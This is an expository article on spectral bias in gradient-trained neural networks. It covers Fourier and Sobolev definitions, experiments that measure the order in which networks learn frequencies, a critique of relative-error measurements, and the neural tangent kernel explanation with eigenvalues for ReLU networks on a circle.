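# Spectral bias and the implicit preference of gradient-trained neural networks for small Sobolev norms

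## What do frequency and smoothness mean for a neural network?

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying parts. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, saw it in their first experiments and named it the frequency principle. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) introduced the name "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. A large network can fit a finite set of examples in infinitely many ways, and a related claim is that gradient descent ends at a fit with a small Sobolev norm, a measure of a function's size that counts its derivatives as well as its values. Both claims attract interest because a built-in preference for smooth functions might explain why networks that can fit even random labels perfectly still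 often predict well on new data.

### The network as a function

For any given setting of its weights, a network is just a function: numbers go in and a number comes out. In an image classifier the inputs are pixel intensities and the output might be a score for "cat". Write f_θ(x) for the output on input x, with θ standing for all the weights. Given N training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the squared loss is

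L(θ) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

and the difference inside the bracket, output minus target, is the residual. Gradient descent computes the slope of L with respect to each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where η is the learning rate. By the chain rule that slope is the average, over the examples, of the residual times ∂f_θ/∂θ. So the residual drives everything. Once it is zero on every example the weights stop moving, whatever the function does between the examples.

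The analysis is simplest when the output is linear in the weights. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, take h(x) = Σ c_s φ_s(x) with fixed functions φ_s, train only the coefficients c_s, and measure the squared loss over a whole box of inputs instead of at sample points. Each training step then multiplies the residual by I − ηS, where η is the step size and S is a fixed operator built from the φ_s. Any part of the target that the φ_s cannot express remains in the residual, while the rest shrinks to zero if η is small enough. A large remaining error at some frequency can therefore mean that the model learns that frequency slowly or that it cannot represent it.

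### Frequency, with one input and with many

On the interval [0,1], any square-integrable function is a sum of waves:

f(x) = a₀ + Σₖ [aₖ cos(2πkx) + bₖ sin(2πkx)], k = 1, 2, 3, …

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full cycles across the interval, and the pair of terms at k is the Fourier component at that frequency. Each component contributes separately to the squared size of the function, ∫f² = a₀² + ½Σ(aₖ² + bₖ²). The residual also has Fourier components, and its component at k is the error that remains at that frequency. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with the target sin(x) + sin(2x). The network's output is close to sin(x) early in training and approaches the full sum only later.

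The smoother a function is, the faster its Fourier coefficients shrink as k grows. They fall like 1/k for a function with a jump, like 1/k² for one with a corner, and faster for smoother functions. Because the waves repeat, a difference between the function's values at the two ends of the interval also counts as a jump. For example, the straight line f(x) = x is smooth between 0 and 1, but its coefficients fall only like 1/k because its values at 0 and 1 differ.

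With many inputs, a wave also has a direction. The basic wave becomes cos(2πk·x), where k is a vector with one entry per input. The wave oscillates along k and is constant at right angles to it. The length of k is the number of cycles per unit of distance, so a low-frequency wave has a short k. Each entry of k measures how quickly the wave oscillates when the corresponding input changes and the others stay fixed.

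The same definition applies to functions of images, but computing the Fourier transform is impractical. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so k has 784 entries, and allowing just two possible values for each already gives about 10²³⁶ vectors. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, point out that nobody could collect enough samples of such a function to take its Fourier transform. It is still practical to measure frequency along a chosen line. For a direction V in the space of images, sin(2πf⟨X,V⟩) is a wave of frequency f that varies only along V, where ⟨X,V⟩ is the position of image X along that direction.

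### Function frequency and image frequency

An image is also a function, from positions to brightness, so it has its own frequencies. A uniformly grey image contains only frequency zero, and sharp edges add high frequencies. Xu and colleagues call these image frequencies and distinguish them from response frequency, the rate at which the network's output changes as its input changes. Spectral bias is a claim only about response frequency, also called function frequency.

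Image frequency and the frequency of a function on images are different properties, and either can be high while the other is low. A function that measures how strongly a picture contains the finest possible checkerboard pattern depends only on the highest image frequency, yet it is linear in the pixels, so its output varies slowly and steadily as the input changes. Uniformly grey pictures, on the other hand, all have image frequency zero, but the function sin(20πb), where b is the picture's brightness, goes through ten full cycles as the picture changes from black to white.

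*Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) says that researchers widely confuse the two notions of frequency, and that the low-first claim need not hold for image frequencies. It also gives a reason why the confusion often doesn't lead to wrong predictions. Low image frequencies dominate most real image collections, so networks may well learn that content first anyway. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found a link of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small natural photographs. Networks most readily learned functions that vary along the low image frequencies common in such photographs, a result that reflects the data as much as the training.

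### Sobolev norms

The L² norm of a function, the square root of ∫f², does not measure how quickly the function varies. The Sobolev norm of order 1 also includes the first derivative, and its square is ∫f² + ∫(f′)². The norm of order m includes every derivative up to the m-th. For functions with corners, such as the outputs of networks built from ReLU units (which compute max(0,u)), f′ means the weak derivative, which is defined through integration by parts and exists even when the function has corners. Such a function has a finite norm of order 1 and an infinite norm of order 2.

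Fourier components give a second route to the same thing. Differentiating sin(2πkx) multiplies its amplitude by 2πk, so each extra derivative multiplies the squared contribution of frequency k by (2πk)². This suggests defining the squared norm of order s directly as

Σₖ (1 + k²)ˢ |cₖ|²

where cₖ is the coefficient at frequency k and the sum becomes an integral for functions on the whole line. Nothing here requires s to be a whole number.

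Conventions for the weight vary. *Hitchhiker's guide to the fractional Sobolev spaces* (Di Nezza, Palatucci and Valdinoci, 2011) uses 1 + |ξ|²ˢ for positive orders and (1 + |ξ|²)ˢ for negative ones, where ξ is frequency, and other texts measure k in radians instead of cycles. For a given positive order, the same functions have a finite norm under all these conventions, and the norms differ by at most a constant factor. That is enough for most of analysis, but not for a claim about which function has the smallest norm, because two norms within a constant factor of each other can have different minimisers.

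Dropping the undifferentiated part leaves a seminorm, which counts only variation. Adding 5 to a function changes its norm and leaves ∫(f′)² alone, and a constant function has seminorm zero. For orders between 0 and 1 there is a version that needs no derivative at all, the Gagliardo seminorm, whose square in one dimension is

∬ |f(x) − f(y)|² / |x − y|¹⁺²ˢ dx dy

The double integral adds up squared differences between values of f over all pairs of points, giving close pairs the most weight. Di Nezza and colleagues prove that when the domain is all of space, it equals the Fourier integral with weight |ξ|²ˢ, up to a constant. As s approaches 1, the double integral multiplied by 1 − s tends to a constant times ∫(f′)².

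### A worked example

The function f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.1 sin(20πx) on [0,1] is a slow wave of frequency 1 plus a ripple of frequency 10 that is one tenth as tall. Its squared Sobolev norm is the sum of the squared norms of the two terms.

| Quantity | Slow term | Fast term | Fast term's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∫f² | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1% |
| ∫(f′)² | 19.7 | 19.7 | 50% |
| ∫(f″)² | 779 | 77,927 | 99% |

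The ripple's squared amplitude is smaller by a factor of 100, but each derivative multiplies its relative contribution by 100. Fractional orders fall in between. At s = ½, the ripple accounts for about 9% of the squared Fourier seminorm.

Suppose a network has learned the slow wave and nothing else. Its residual is the ripple with a minus sign, and the squared loss is 99% lower than it would be for an output of zero. Training looks nearly finished from the loss curve, but the squared error in the first derivative has fallen by only half, and the squared error in the second derivative has barely fallen.

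Changing the order of the derivative can even reverse which of two functions is smoother. Measured by the first derivative, f is much smoother than g(x) = sin(6πx), a single wave with three cycles, with ∫(f′)² ≈ 39 against 178 for g. Measured by the second derivative, g is smoother, with ∫(g″)² ≈ 63,121 against 78,706 for f. The claim that "training prefers smooth functions" is therefore not definite until the order is specified. The units of k also matter, though less. In the full norm of order 1, the ripple's share is 34% if k is measured in cycles and 49% if it is measured in radians, while in the seminorm it is 50% either way.

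### Order of learning and choice of solution

With these definitions the two claims from the opening become precise enough to test.

The first is that the low-frequency part of the residual shrinks before the high-frequency part during training. Papers differ in how strictly they state this. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares single frequencies and requires the error at the shorter frequency vector to decay much faster than the error at the longer one. *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* (2026) splits the squared loss at a cutoff and requires only that the part below the cutoff shrinks first, so individual frequencies can be exceptions. Wang and Gu prove this order in their linear setting for pairs of frequencies that meet certain conditions, and they state that lower frequencies do not always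 converge faster.

The other claim is that, among all the functions that fit the data, training selects one with a small Sobolev norm. This is a case of implicit regularisation, a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than a penalty in the loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists identifying the algorithm's implicit preference as one of the organising problems of deep learning theory. There is always more than one perfect fit, because adding any function that is zero at the training points to one perfect fit gives another. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, use neural networks on a physics problem whose constraints admit infinitely many solutions. Small networks trained on these constraints settle within a few percent of the physically correct solution,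 and the team attributes this to a preference for smoothness.

How fast training learns a function and which function it selects are different properties, though the literature often conflates them. Rahaman and colleagues, for example, present spectral bias as a "slightly shifted view" of implicit regularisation, in which simple functions are the ones that training learns faster. A model with three weights is enough to show the difference between speed and selection.

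Suppose we train the model h(x) = Σ aₖθₖ sin(2πkx), with k = 1, 10 and 100, where the θₖ are trainable and the scales aₖ are fixed. The training data are the values of the example function f at the 100 evenly spaced points 0, 0.01, …, 0.99. On those points, the waves at k = 1 and k = 10 are orthogonal, and the wave at k = 100 crosses zero at every point. In the limit of small steps, the error at k = 1 and at k = 10 decays like exp(−aₖ²t/2), where t is training time. The weight θ₁₀₀ never changes because its gradient is zero.

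With aₖ = 1/k, the slow wave converges 100 times faster than the ripple. If θ₁ and θ₁₀ both start at 0, then by t = 10 the slow wave's error is below 1% of its initial value, while the ripple's is still at 95%. But if θ₁₀₀ starts at a value that gives its wave an amplitude of 0.1, that wave is still there at the end of training. The model then fits every data point, but its squared first-derivative seminorm is 51 times that of the smoothest available fit. So the claim that training learns low frequencies first is true in this example, but the claim that it ends at the smoothest fit is false.

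Suppose instead that all three weights start at zero and the speeds are reversed, with a₁ = 0.1 and a₁₀ = 1. The model learns the ripple first and the slow wave 100 times more slowly. It still finishes at f, which, for every positive order, has the smallest Sobolev norm among the functions this model can use to fit the data. So the claim about the end function holds even though the claim about the order of learning fails. Speeds can also be reversed outside this contrived model. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes a simple choice of input features for which frequencies near a chosen value are learned before the low ones.

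Suppose we add one more wave, at k = 101. It coincides with the k = 1 wave on the 100 sample points, so the two fit the data equally well. Gradient descent from zero divides the required amplitude between them in the ratio a₁² to a₁₀₁². With aₖ = 1/k, all but about one part in ten thousand goes to the slow wave, while with aₖ = k, nearly all of it goes to the fast one. The selected fit therefore depends on the same numbers aₖ² that set the speeds, which can connect the claims. For aₖ = 1/k, the selected fit is the one with the smallest first-derivative seminorm. That result requires fixed features, a start at zero, and scales that fall with frequency in the right way.

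## How is the order of learning measured, and what do experiments show?

For a network with one input, the standard tool for measuring the order of learning is the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a list of evenly spaced values into waves. At regular intervals during training, the experimenter evaluates the network h at the N points xⱼ = j/N and computes

ĥₖ = (1/N) Σⱼ h(xⱼ) exp(−2πikj/N)

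for each frequency k of interest, where i is the imaginary unit. The same sum over the target's values gives ŷₖ. Each of these complex numbers encodes the height of the wave at frequency k and its phase, meaning where its crests fall. Some experiments track the amplitude ratio |ĥₖ|/|ŷₖ|, which rises towards 1 as the network learns the component. Others track the relative error |ĥₖ − ŷₖ|/|ŷₖ|, which falls towards 0. The relative error is stricter, because a wave with the right height and the wrong phase already has an amplitude ratio of 1.

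A grid cannot distinguish all frequencies. In the earlier example, the waves at k = 1 and k = 101 coincided on the 100 points. Fast wiggles between the grid points therefore appear in the transform as slow waves, an effect called aliasing. If the grid is also the training set, the transform measures only how well the network fits the training points. A finer grid solves both problems.

The edges of the interval cause a different error. A difference J between the network's values at the two ends counts as a jump, which adds a wave of amplitude about J/(πk) at every frequency k. For J = 1 and k = 10, the amplitude is about 0.03, which can hide a weak component of the target. The method also needs a full grid of inputs, so it can't be used for images.

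### Sums of sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues ran the best-known version of this experiment in 2018. Their target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, …, 50 and random phases, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units for 80,000 steps, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every step used all 200 points, so random sampling of the data could not affect the order of learning. They computed the amplitude ratios on the same points every 100 steps and averaged them over ten runs.

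In one setting, all ten waves had amplitude 1. In the other, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. The network learned the lower frequencies first in both. The second setting is the stronger test because the frequency-50 wave contributes 100 times as much to the squared loss as the frequency-5 wave, so a network that removed the largest part of the loss first would have started with frequency 50.

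Kiessling and Thor (2022) later trained a smaller ReLU network on four waves of equal height at randomly drawn points in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, and the network again learned the faster oscillations after the slower ones. Xu and colleagues had found the same order for sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x) with a single hidden layer of 8,000 tanh units. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025) still use that function as their illustration in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*.

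The order depends on the scale of the initial weights. Xu and colleagues trained a network to map a pixel's coordinates to its brightness in a photograph, and tracked the five strongest low-frequency peaks along one row. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.08, the peaks converged in order from lowest to highest frequency. With a standard deviation of 1, there was no clear order. That network still fitted the training pixels, but its output on the pixels between them was very noisy.

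Rahaman and colleagues also tested how sensitive each learned frequency component is to changes in the weights. They trained on waves of equal amplitude with frequencies from 10 to 50, then moved all the weights a fixed distance in a random direction and recomputed the amplitudes, averaging over 100 directions. The high frequencies lost much more of their amplitude than the low ones. They interpret this to mean that high-frequency functions need finely tuned weights and so occupy a small part of weight space. This test of the trained network does not establish the order of learning, but it suggests why gradient descent might reach such functions late.

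In another test, the target was a single spike, which contains every frequency at the same amplitude. Within 60,000 steps, deeper networks learned much higher frequencies than shallow ones. Extra width helped less, and a tight cap on the size of the weights kept the network from fitting the high frequencies at all.

### Data on a curve

When data lie on a curve inside a larger space, a target has one frequency along the curve and another in the surrounding space. Rahaman and colleagues separated them with flower-shaped curves in the plane,

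γ(z) = (1 + ½ sin 2πLz) · (cos 2πz, sin 2πz),

where z runs from 0 to 1 and L is the number of petals. With L = 0 the curve is a circle. The target was a sum of ten waves in z, with frequencies from 20 to 200, but the network received only the two plane coordinates of each of 1,000 points.

As the number of petals grew from 0 to 16, the bias weakened and the training error fell faster, because the petals lengthen the curve. With 16 petals the curve is about 33 units long, against 6.3 for the circle. A signal with 200 cycles per circuit therefore has about 32 cycles per unit of distance on the circle but only about 6, on average, on the flower. So a network can produce a high frequency along the data from a lower frequency in its input space, and only the frequency in input space makes the signal hard to learn. An experiment that measures frequency along the data can miss a bias that is present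 in the input space.

### Label noise on MNIST

Experiments on images have to be less direct. Rahaman and colleagues took two classes of MNIST digits, with targets 0 and 1, and added a wave β sin(k‖x‖) to the targets, where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values. They trained networks on the noisy targets and measured the loss on other images with clean targets.

Low-frequency noise raised this validation loss, and the effect grew with the noise amplitude β. High-frequency noise hardly changed the best validation loss, even at large amplitudes. The loss dipped early in training and then rose again, which they attribute to the network learning the digits before the noise. "High frequency" is relative here, because no image in the 784-dimensional unit cube has length above 28. At k = 0.5, one of their higher settings, the wave completes just over two cycles across the whole range of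 lengths.

The dip by itself is weak evidence. Suppose a network learned everything at one common rate, so that at some moment its output is a fraction p of the noisy target. If the clean target has squared size T and the noise, uncorrelated with it, has squared size B, the loss against the clean target is

(1 − p)²T + p²B.

This loss also falls at first, reaches its minimum at p = T/(T + B), and then rises. But its minimum value, TB/(T + B), grows with the noise regardless of the noise's frequency. The evidence that the network learns low frequencies first is therefore that the best loss barely changed with the amplitude of high-frequency noise but did change with that of low-frequency noise.

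A second version of the test comes closer to measuring frequency itself. The team used the similarities between training images to compute a set of patterns over those images, ordered from slowly to rapidly varying. For points on a line, such patterns resemble sine waves of increasing frequency. The team then added noise to the target, with the strongest noise in the most rapidly varying patterns. The network matched the clean target at around step 200, when the validation loss was lowest, and fitted the noise afterwards.

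### Projection and filtering

Xu and colleagues objected that added noise contaminates the labels and that the MNIST tests covered only one fairly shallow network with a squared loss. They designed two methods that work on unmodified data.

The projection method measures frequency along a single direction p, the one in which the images vary most, so only each image's position p·xᵢ matters. For one of the ten class outputs, it computes

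ŷₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−2πik p·xᵢ)

from the labels yᵢ, does the same for the network's outputs, and tracks the relative error at chosen frequencies. On MNIST, with a fully connected tanh network, and on CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network, the low frequencies converged first. The team saw similar behaviour for other outputs and other directions, but nobody can check every direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

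The filtering method covers all directions at once, at the cost of resolution. It replaces each label with a weighted average of the labels of nearby images,

yᵢ(low) = Σⱼ yⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ) / Σⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ), where G(x) = exp(−|x|²/2δ),

and treats the remainder, yᵢ − yᵢ(low), as the high-frequency part. A larger δ averages over a wider neighbourhood and keeps only slower variation. Applying the same filter to the network's outputs gives a relative error for each part. The low-frequency error fell much faster for every filter width shown, including for VGG16, a deep image classifier that was in common use at the time.

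They also ran a check that doesn't use relative errors, tracking the distance between the network's output and the smoothed labels. As they predicted, this distance first fell and then rose, and it reached its minimum earlier for wider filters. But this would also happen in a network that starts near zero and learns all frequencies at the same rate. The algebra is that of the dip on MNIST, with T now the squared size of the smoothed labels and B that of the remainder. A wider filter lowers T and raises B, so the minimum comes sooner. The check can therefore rule out that high frequencies are learned first, but it can't establish that low frequencies are.

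### The contrast with Jacobi iteration

Not all methods that improve a solution step by step learn low frequencies first. Xu and colleagues compared a network with Jacobi iteration, a classical method for solving equations on a grid. They tested both on Poisson's equation, −u″ = g, which gives, for example, the shape u of a stretched string under a load g.

At each step, Jacobi iteration replaces the value at every grid point with the average of its two neighbours plus a term from the load. On a grid with n intervals, this multiplies the k-th wave in the error by cos(kπ/n). With n = 1,000, the slowest wave shrinks by a factor of 0.999995 per step and needs about 470,000 steps to fall tenfold. The wave with k = 250 shrinks by a factor of 0.71 and needs seven. Averaging neighbours quickly flattens a ripple but hardly changes a broad hump. (Plain Jacobi is also slow for waves near the limit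 of the grid, a problem that a damped version fixes.)

The network learned in the opposite order. It represented u directly and trained on an energy whose minimum is the solution, and the low-frequency peaks of u converged first. The team then combined the two methods, training the network until it had learned the low frequencies and then using Jacobi iteration for the rest. Switching too early left low-frequency error for Jacobi iteration to remove, while switching too late wasted time as the network slowly learned the high frequencies.

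### A single number for the bias

Curves for individual frequencies are hard to compare between targets. Kiessling and Thor condense them into one number. They take the variance of the residual as a fraction of the variance of the target, and split this fraction at a cutoff frequency into a low part E_low and a high part E_high. The spectral bias is then

SB = (E_high − E_low) / (E_high + E_low).

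The measure runs from −1 to 1. At 0, low and high frequencies contribute equally to the error, and at 0.8, low frequencies account for 10% of the error and high frequencies for 90%.

The definition requires half of the target's variance to lie below the cutoff, which earlier work had let the experimenter choose. Which frequencies count as high therefore depends on the target, and a network that outputs a constant scores 0. The definition also weights each input by how often it occurs in the data, so the score splits up the same squared error that training minimises.

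Two methods estimate the score. One uses a Fourier transform on an even grid, which takes little computation for one input, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The other sums over all pairs of N scattered data points. Its computation grows as N² but only linearly with the number of inputs, though it needs an estimate of the data's density. The two methods gave almost identical values on a one-dimensional test function, around 0.7 throughout training. For a network fitted to a photograph, the score rose above 0.8.

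The score measures how the error is distributed across frequencies, not its total size. For a fixed total number of units, deeper networks had a higher spectral bias and a smaller overall error.

### Absolute and relative error

Many of these measurements divide the error at each frequency by the size of the target's component at that frequency. This is usually done because most natural targets have smaller components at higher frequencies, which could otherwise confound the comparison (*CFNN*, 2026). *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) shows that the division can also create the appearance of a bias.

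They studied operator learning, in which a network takes one function as input and returns another. The problem was again Poisson's equation, on the interval from 0 to 1 with u = 0 at both ends. The input was the load f at 128 grid points, and the target was the solution u at the same points. Both are sums of 128 sine waves, or modes, where mode k has k half-cycles across the interval. Solving the equation divides the k-th coefficient of f by about (πk)², so the solution is always smoother than the load.

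The team drew random loads of two kinds. In "smooth forcing" the typical size of the k-th coefficient falls like 1/k², and in "white forcing" it is the same for every k. The typical size U_k of the k-th coefficient in the solution then falls like 1/k⁴ for smooth forcing and 1/k² for white forcing. The team trained five models with Adam for 12,000 steps, with 512 fresh examples at each step. Two of the models are Fourier neural operators (FNOs), which transform their input into waves, apply trainable weights to each wave, and transform back. Two of the five models use GELU, a smooth nonlinearity similar to ReLU.

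| Model | Error after smooth forcing | Error after white forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trainable factor for each of the first 32 modes | None in those modes, total in the rest | Same |
| FNO without nonlinearity | Jagged, with high modes learned last | Tiny, apart from a constant offset visible in two high modes |
| FNO with GELU | Almost flat beyond the lowest modes | Almost flat beyond the lowest modes |
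| Dense network with GELU | Flat beyond the lowest modes | Flat beyond the lowest modes |
| Dense network without nonlinearity | Flat beyond the lowest modes, at the highest level | At the limit of machine precision |

The entries describe the absolute error E_k, the typical size of the error in the k-th mode over 4,096 test loads. For the dense network with GELU, E_k was nearly the same at high and low k, and training lowered it at all k together. The relative error E_k/U_k still grew with k, like k⁴ under smooth forcing and k² under white forcing, because U_k decreased with k.

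With smooth forcing, the dense GELU network ended with an error of about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ per mode. The target's coefficients, roughly 0.1/k⁴, drop below that at about the seventh mode. By the twentieth mode the error is about 65 times the target's coefficient, though it is no larger than the error at mode eight. A plot of relative error would make it look as if the network had learned the first few modes and failed on the rest.

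A flat error can also make low frequencies appear to be learned first. Suppose the error is 0.01 at every frequency and halves every 100 steps, and the target has amplitude 1 at a low frequency and 0.01 at a high one. The relative errors are then 1% and 100%, and the high frequency needs another 664 steps to reach 1%, although the absolute errors are equal throughout. Ainslie and colleagues checked directly when the modes reached their final error level. Among modes where the error exceeds the target, these times were essentially the same in the dense networks but differed by up to a factor of about ten in the FNOs.

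The patterns of error that shrink slowly explain this result. Near the end of training, the team computed the matrix that converts the current errors into their next change. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of error, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which that pattern shrinks. Most of the remaining error was in slow patterns. In the dense networks, each slow pattern was a mixture of many sine waves, statistically indistinguishable from a random one, so the remaining error spread evenly over the modes. In the FNO without nonlinearity under smooth forcing, each pattern was a single sine wave. That model did learn high modes more slowly, because smooth forcing rarely contains them.

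Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, also found that relative and absolute error follow different patterns. They used DeepONets, another design for operator learning, to predict how waves evolve, and split the output into modes ordered by their size in the training data. After plain gradient descent, the relative error was small for roughly the first ten modes and close to 100% for the rest. The absolute error peaked between modes 12 and 17, which training fit poorly but which were still large enough to matter. Weighting every mode equally in the loss substantially reduced the training error in all of them, although the small modes then overfitted. So part of the order in which the modes were learned came from how much each contributed to the loss.

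### Which measurements stand

These findings cast doubt on measurements that combine relative error with a target whose amplitudes fall as frequency rises. The doubt applies to the projection and filtering results of Xu and colleagues, since low frequencies dominate the labels of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also applies to the network's results in the comparison with Jacobi iteration, because the waves in that solution have heights of 1, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/36. Jacobi's order follows from the algebra and is not in doubt. The networks may still have learned low frequencies first in each case, but the relative errors alone cannot distinguish this from an equal absolute error at every frequency.

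The score defined by Kiessling and Thor has the same weakness, even though its cutoff splits the target's variance in half. When the target's spectrum falls with frequency, the lower half of the variance fits into a narrow band, and all the remaining frequencies count as high. In the Poisson problem, the first mode alone holds more than 90% of the variance, so an equal error in all 128 modes would score 0.98. For their one-dimensional test function, the cutoff is at an angular frequency of about 2, and an error spread evenly up to 100, where the function's spectrum ends, would score about 0.95. The 0.7 they measured is therefore not evidence that the absolute error increased with frequency.

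The objection doesn't apply to the experiments with equal amplitudes, because their absolute and relative errors differ only by a constant factor. It applies even less to the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues with rising amplitudes. An equal absolute error would have made the relative error ten times smaller at frequency 50 than at frequency 5, yet they saw the fast waves lag behind. The objection also doesn't apply to the spike, which has a flat spectrum, or to the finding that fast label noise hardly affects the best validation loss.

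The flat error result covers only networks that output the solution at all grid points at once. The modes in the Poisson problem count oscillations from one output position to the next, whereas function frequency describes how the output changes as the input moves. A dense network's architecture does not encode the order of its 128 outputs. Applying the same shuffle to the grid points of every solution in the training data would not change how training proceeds, so nothing in the architecture favours smooth solutions over jagged ones. If a network instead takes the position x as its input, its output varies continuously with x. The warning about dividing by a falling spectrum applies to both kinds of network.

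## Why does gradient descent learn low frequencies first?

A network uses the same weights for every input, so a gradient step on one training example also changes its output on other inputs. The main explanation of spectral bias starts from the pattern of these changes.

Write ∇f(x) for the list of derivatives of the output on input x, one for each weight. A gradient step on a single example x′ with residual r(x′) moves the weights by −η r(x′)∇f(x′). To first order, the output on another input x then changes by −η r(x′)K(x, x′), where

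K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. A step that raises the output on x′ also raises it on x if K(x, x′) is large and positive, but doesn't change it if K(x, x′) is zero.

### Exponential decay

If gradient descent uses all N examples and takes very small steps, the side effects add up to an equation for the residual at any input:

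dr(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

In the limit of infinitely small steps this is exact for the squared loss, whatever the network. The difficulty is that K itself changes as the weights move. Bowman and Montúfar, in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, set out two idealisations that make the equation solvable. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, each weight barely moves and K stays nearly constant, which is the kernel regime. With unlimited data, the average over examples becomes an average over the distribution of inputs, with density ρ:

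dr(x)/dt = −∫ K(x, s) r(s) ρ(s) ds

The integral turns one function into another. For some special functions φ, the eigenfunctions, it changes only the size and not the shape: ∫ K(x, s) φ(s) ρ(s) ds = λφ(x). The factor λ is the eigenvalue. If the residual starts out as φ, the equation reduces to dr/dt = −λr, and the residual shrinks like exp(−λt). Because K is symmetric, any starting residual is a sum of orthogonal eigenfunctions, and each coefficient decays independently of the others:

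cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) exp(−λᵢt)

The argument so far does not involve frequency. For gradient descent to learn low frequencies first, the eigenfunctions must be waves and the eigenvalues must shrink as frequency rises.

Suppose both conditions hold, with λ = 1/k², and the target contains waves at frequencies 1, 4 and 16. The network's output starts at zero. After 16 units of time, the fractions of the three waves still missing are

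exp(−16) ≈ 10⁻⁷, exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and exp(−1/16) ≈ 0.94.

The lowest-frequency wave has been learned to seven digits, while the highest-frequency wave has barely been learned at all. Reducing the error to 5% takes about 3, 48 and 767 units of time, from the lowest frequency to the highest. The heights of the waves don't affect these fractions, so making the frequency-16 wave ten times taller would still leave 94% of it missing. This fits the rising-amplitude experiment of Rahaman and colleagues.

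A larger learning rate does not close the gap. Each step of size η multiplies the coefficient of a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, and training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The pattern therefore needs on the order of λ_max/λ steps, by the estimate in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. In the example, the frequency-16 wave needs on the order of 256 steps.

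### Waves on a circle

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly around a circle. Their network has two layers of weights,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

with m hidden units. Training adjusts the first-layer weights wᵣ, while the second-layer weights aᵣ stay fixed at +1 or −1.

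The random initial weights have no preferred direction, so in a wide network K depends only on the angle u between two inputs. That symmetry is enough to make waves the eigenfunctions. If θ is the position on the circle, then

∫ K(θ − θ′) cos(kθ′) dθ′ = cos(kθ) ∫ K(u) cos(ku) du.

Substituting θ′ = θ − u and expanding the cosine shows that cos(kθ) is an eigenfunction of the kernel, because K(u) = K(−u) makes the sin(ku) term integrate to zero. The same holds for sin(kθ), and the eigenvalue is the kernel's Fourier coefficient at k, up to a constant. On a higher-dimensional sphere, by symmetry, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines, and their degree k takes the place of frequency.

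The eigenvalues depend on the shape of the kernel. The derivative with respect to wᵣ is ±x/√m if unit r is active on x, meaning that wᵣ·x is positive, and zero otherwise. K is therefore x·x′ times the fraction of units active on both inputs. For inputs at angle u that fraction is (π − |u|)/2π, so

K(u) = cos(u) (π − |u|) / 2π.

This function has a corner at u = 0, so its Fourier coefficients fall like 1/k². The eigenvalues therefore fall at the same rate, and the learning time grows like k².

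An exception arises because the kernel has a second corner of the same size at u = π, where the inputs are opposite each other. The contributions of the two corners add at even frequencies and cancel at odd ones. Basri and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue is exactly zero for every odd frequency from 3 up, and that the network cannot represent those waves.

The second result follows more quickly from the identity max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. In each unit's output, the first term is proportional to w·x, which is a wave of frequency 1. The second term is proportional to |w·x|, which has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies. A network of this kind therefore can't produce cos 3θ at any width.

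The network can still match cos 3θ at a finite number of points. Basri and colleagues fitted a network with 2,000 hidden units to 51 samples of cos 3θ by adjusting only the second layer. The fit passed through every sample but was badly wrong between them. This is aliasing again, because cos 48θ equals cos 3θ on 51 evenly spaced points, so the even frequency 48 can stand in for 3. When they instead trained the first layer by gradient descent on 1,001 points, the error on odd frequencies hardly fell. The lowest even frequency that could stand in for 3 on 1,001 evenly spaced points is 998, and its eigenvalue is about 75,000 times smaller than that of frequency 4.

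Bias terms, constants that each unit adds before applying the ReLU, solve the problem. They change the kernel to (cos u + 1)(π − |u|)/4π, which has no corner at u = π. The eigenvalues, up to a common factor, are:

| Frequency | Without bias terms | With bias terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 1/4 | 1/π² + 1/8 |
| k even, 2 or more | 2(k² + 1) / π²(k² − 1)² | (k² + 1) / π²(k² − 1)² |
| k odd, 3 or more | 0 | 1 / π²k² |

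The k² rule is only approximate at low frequencies. With bias terms, the eigenvalue at frequency 1 is 20 times the eigenvalue at frequency 3, whereas the rule gives a factor of 9.

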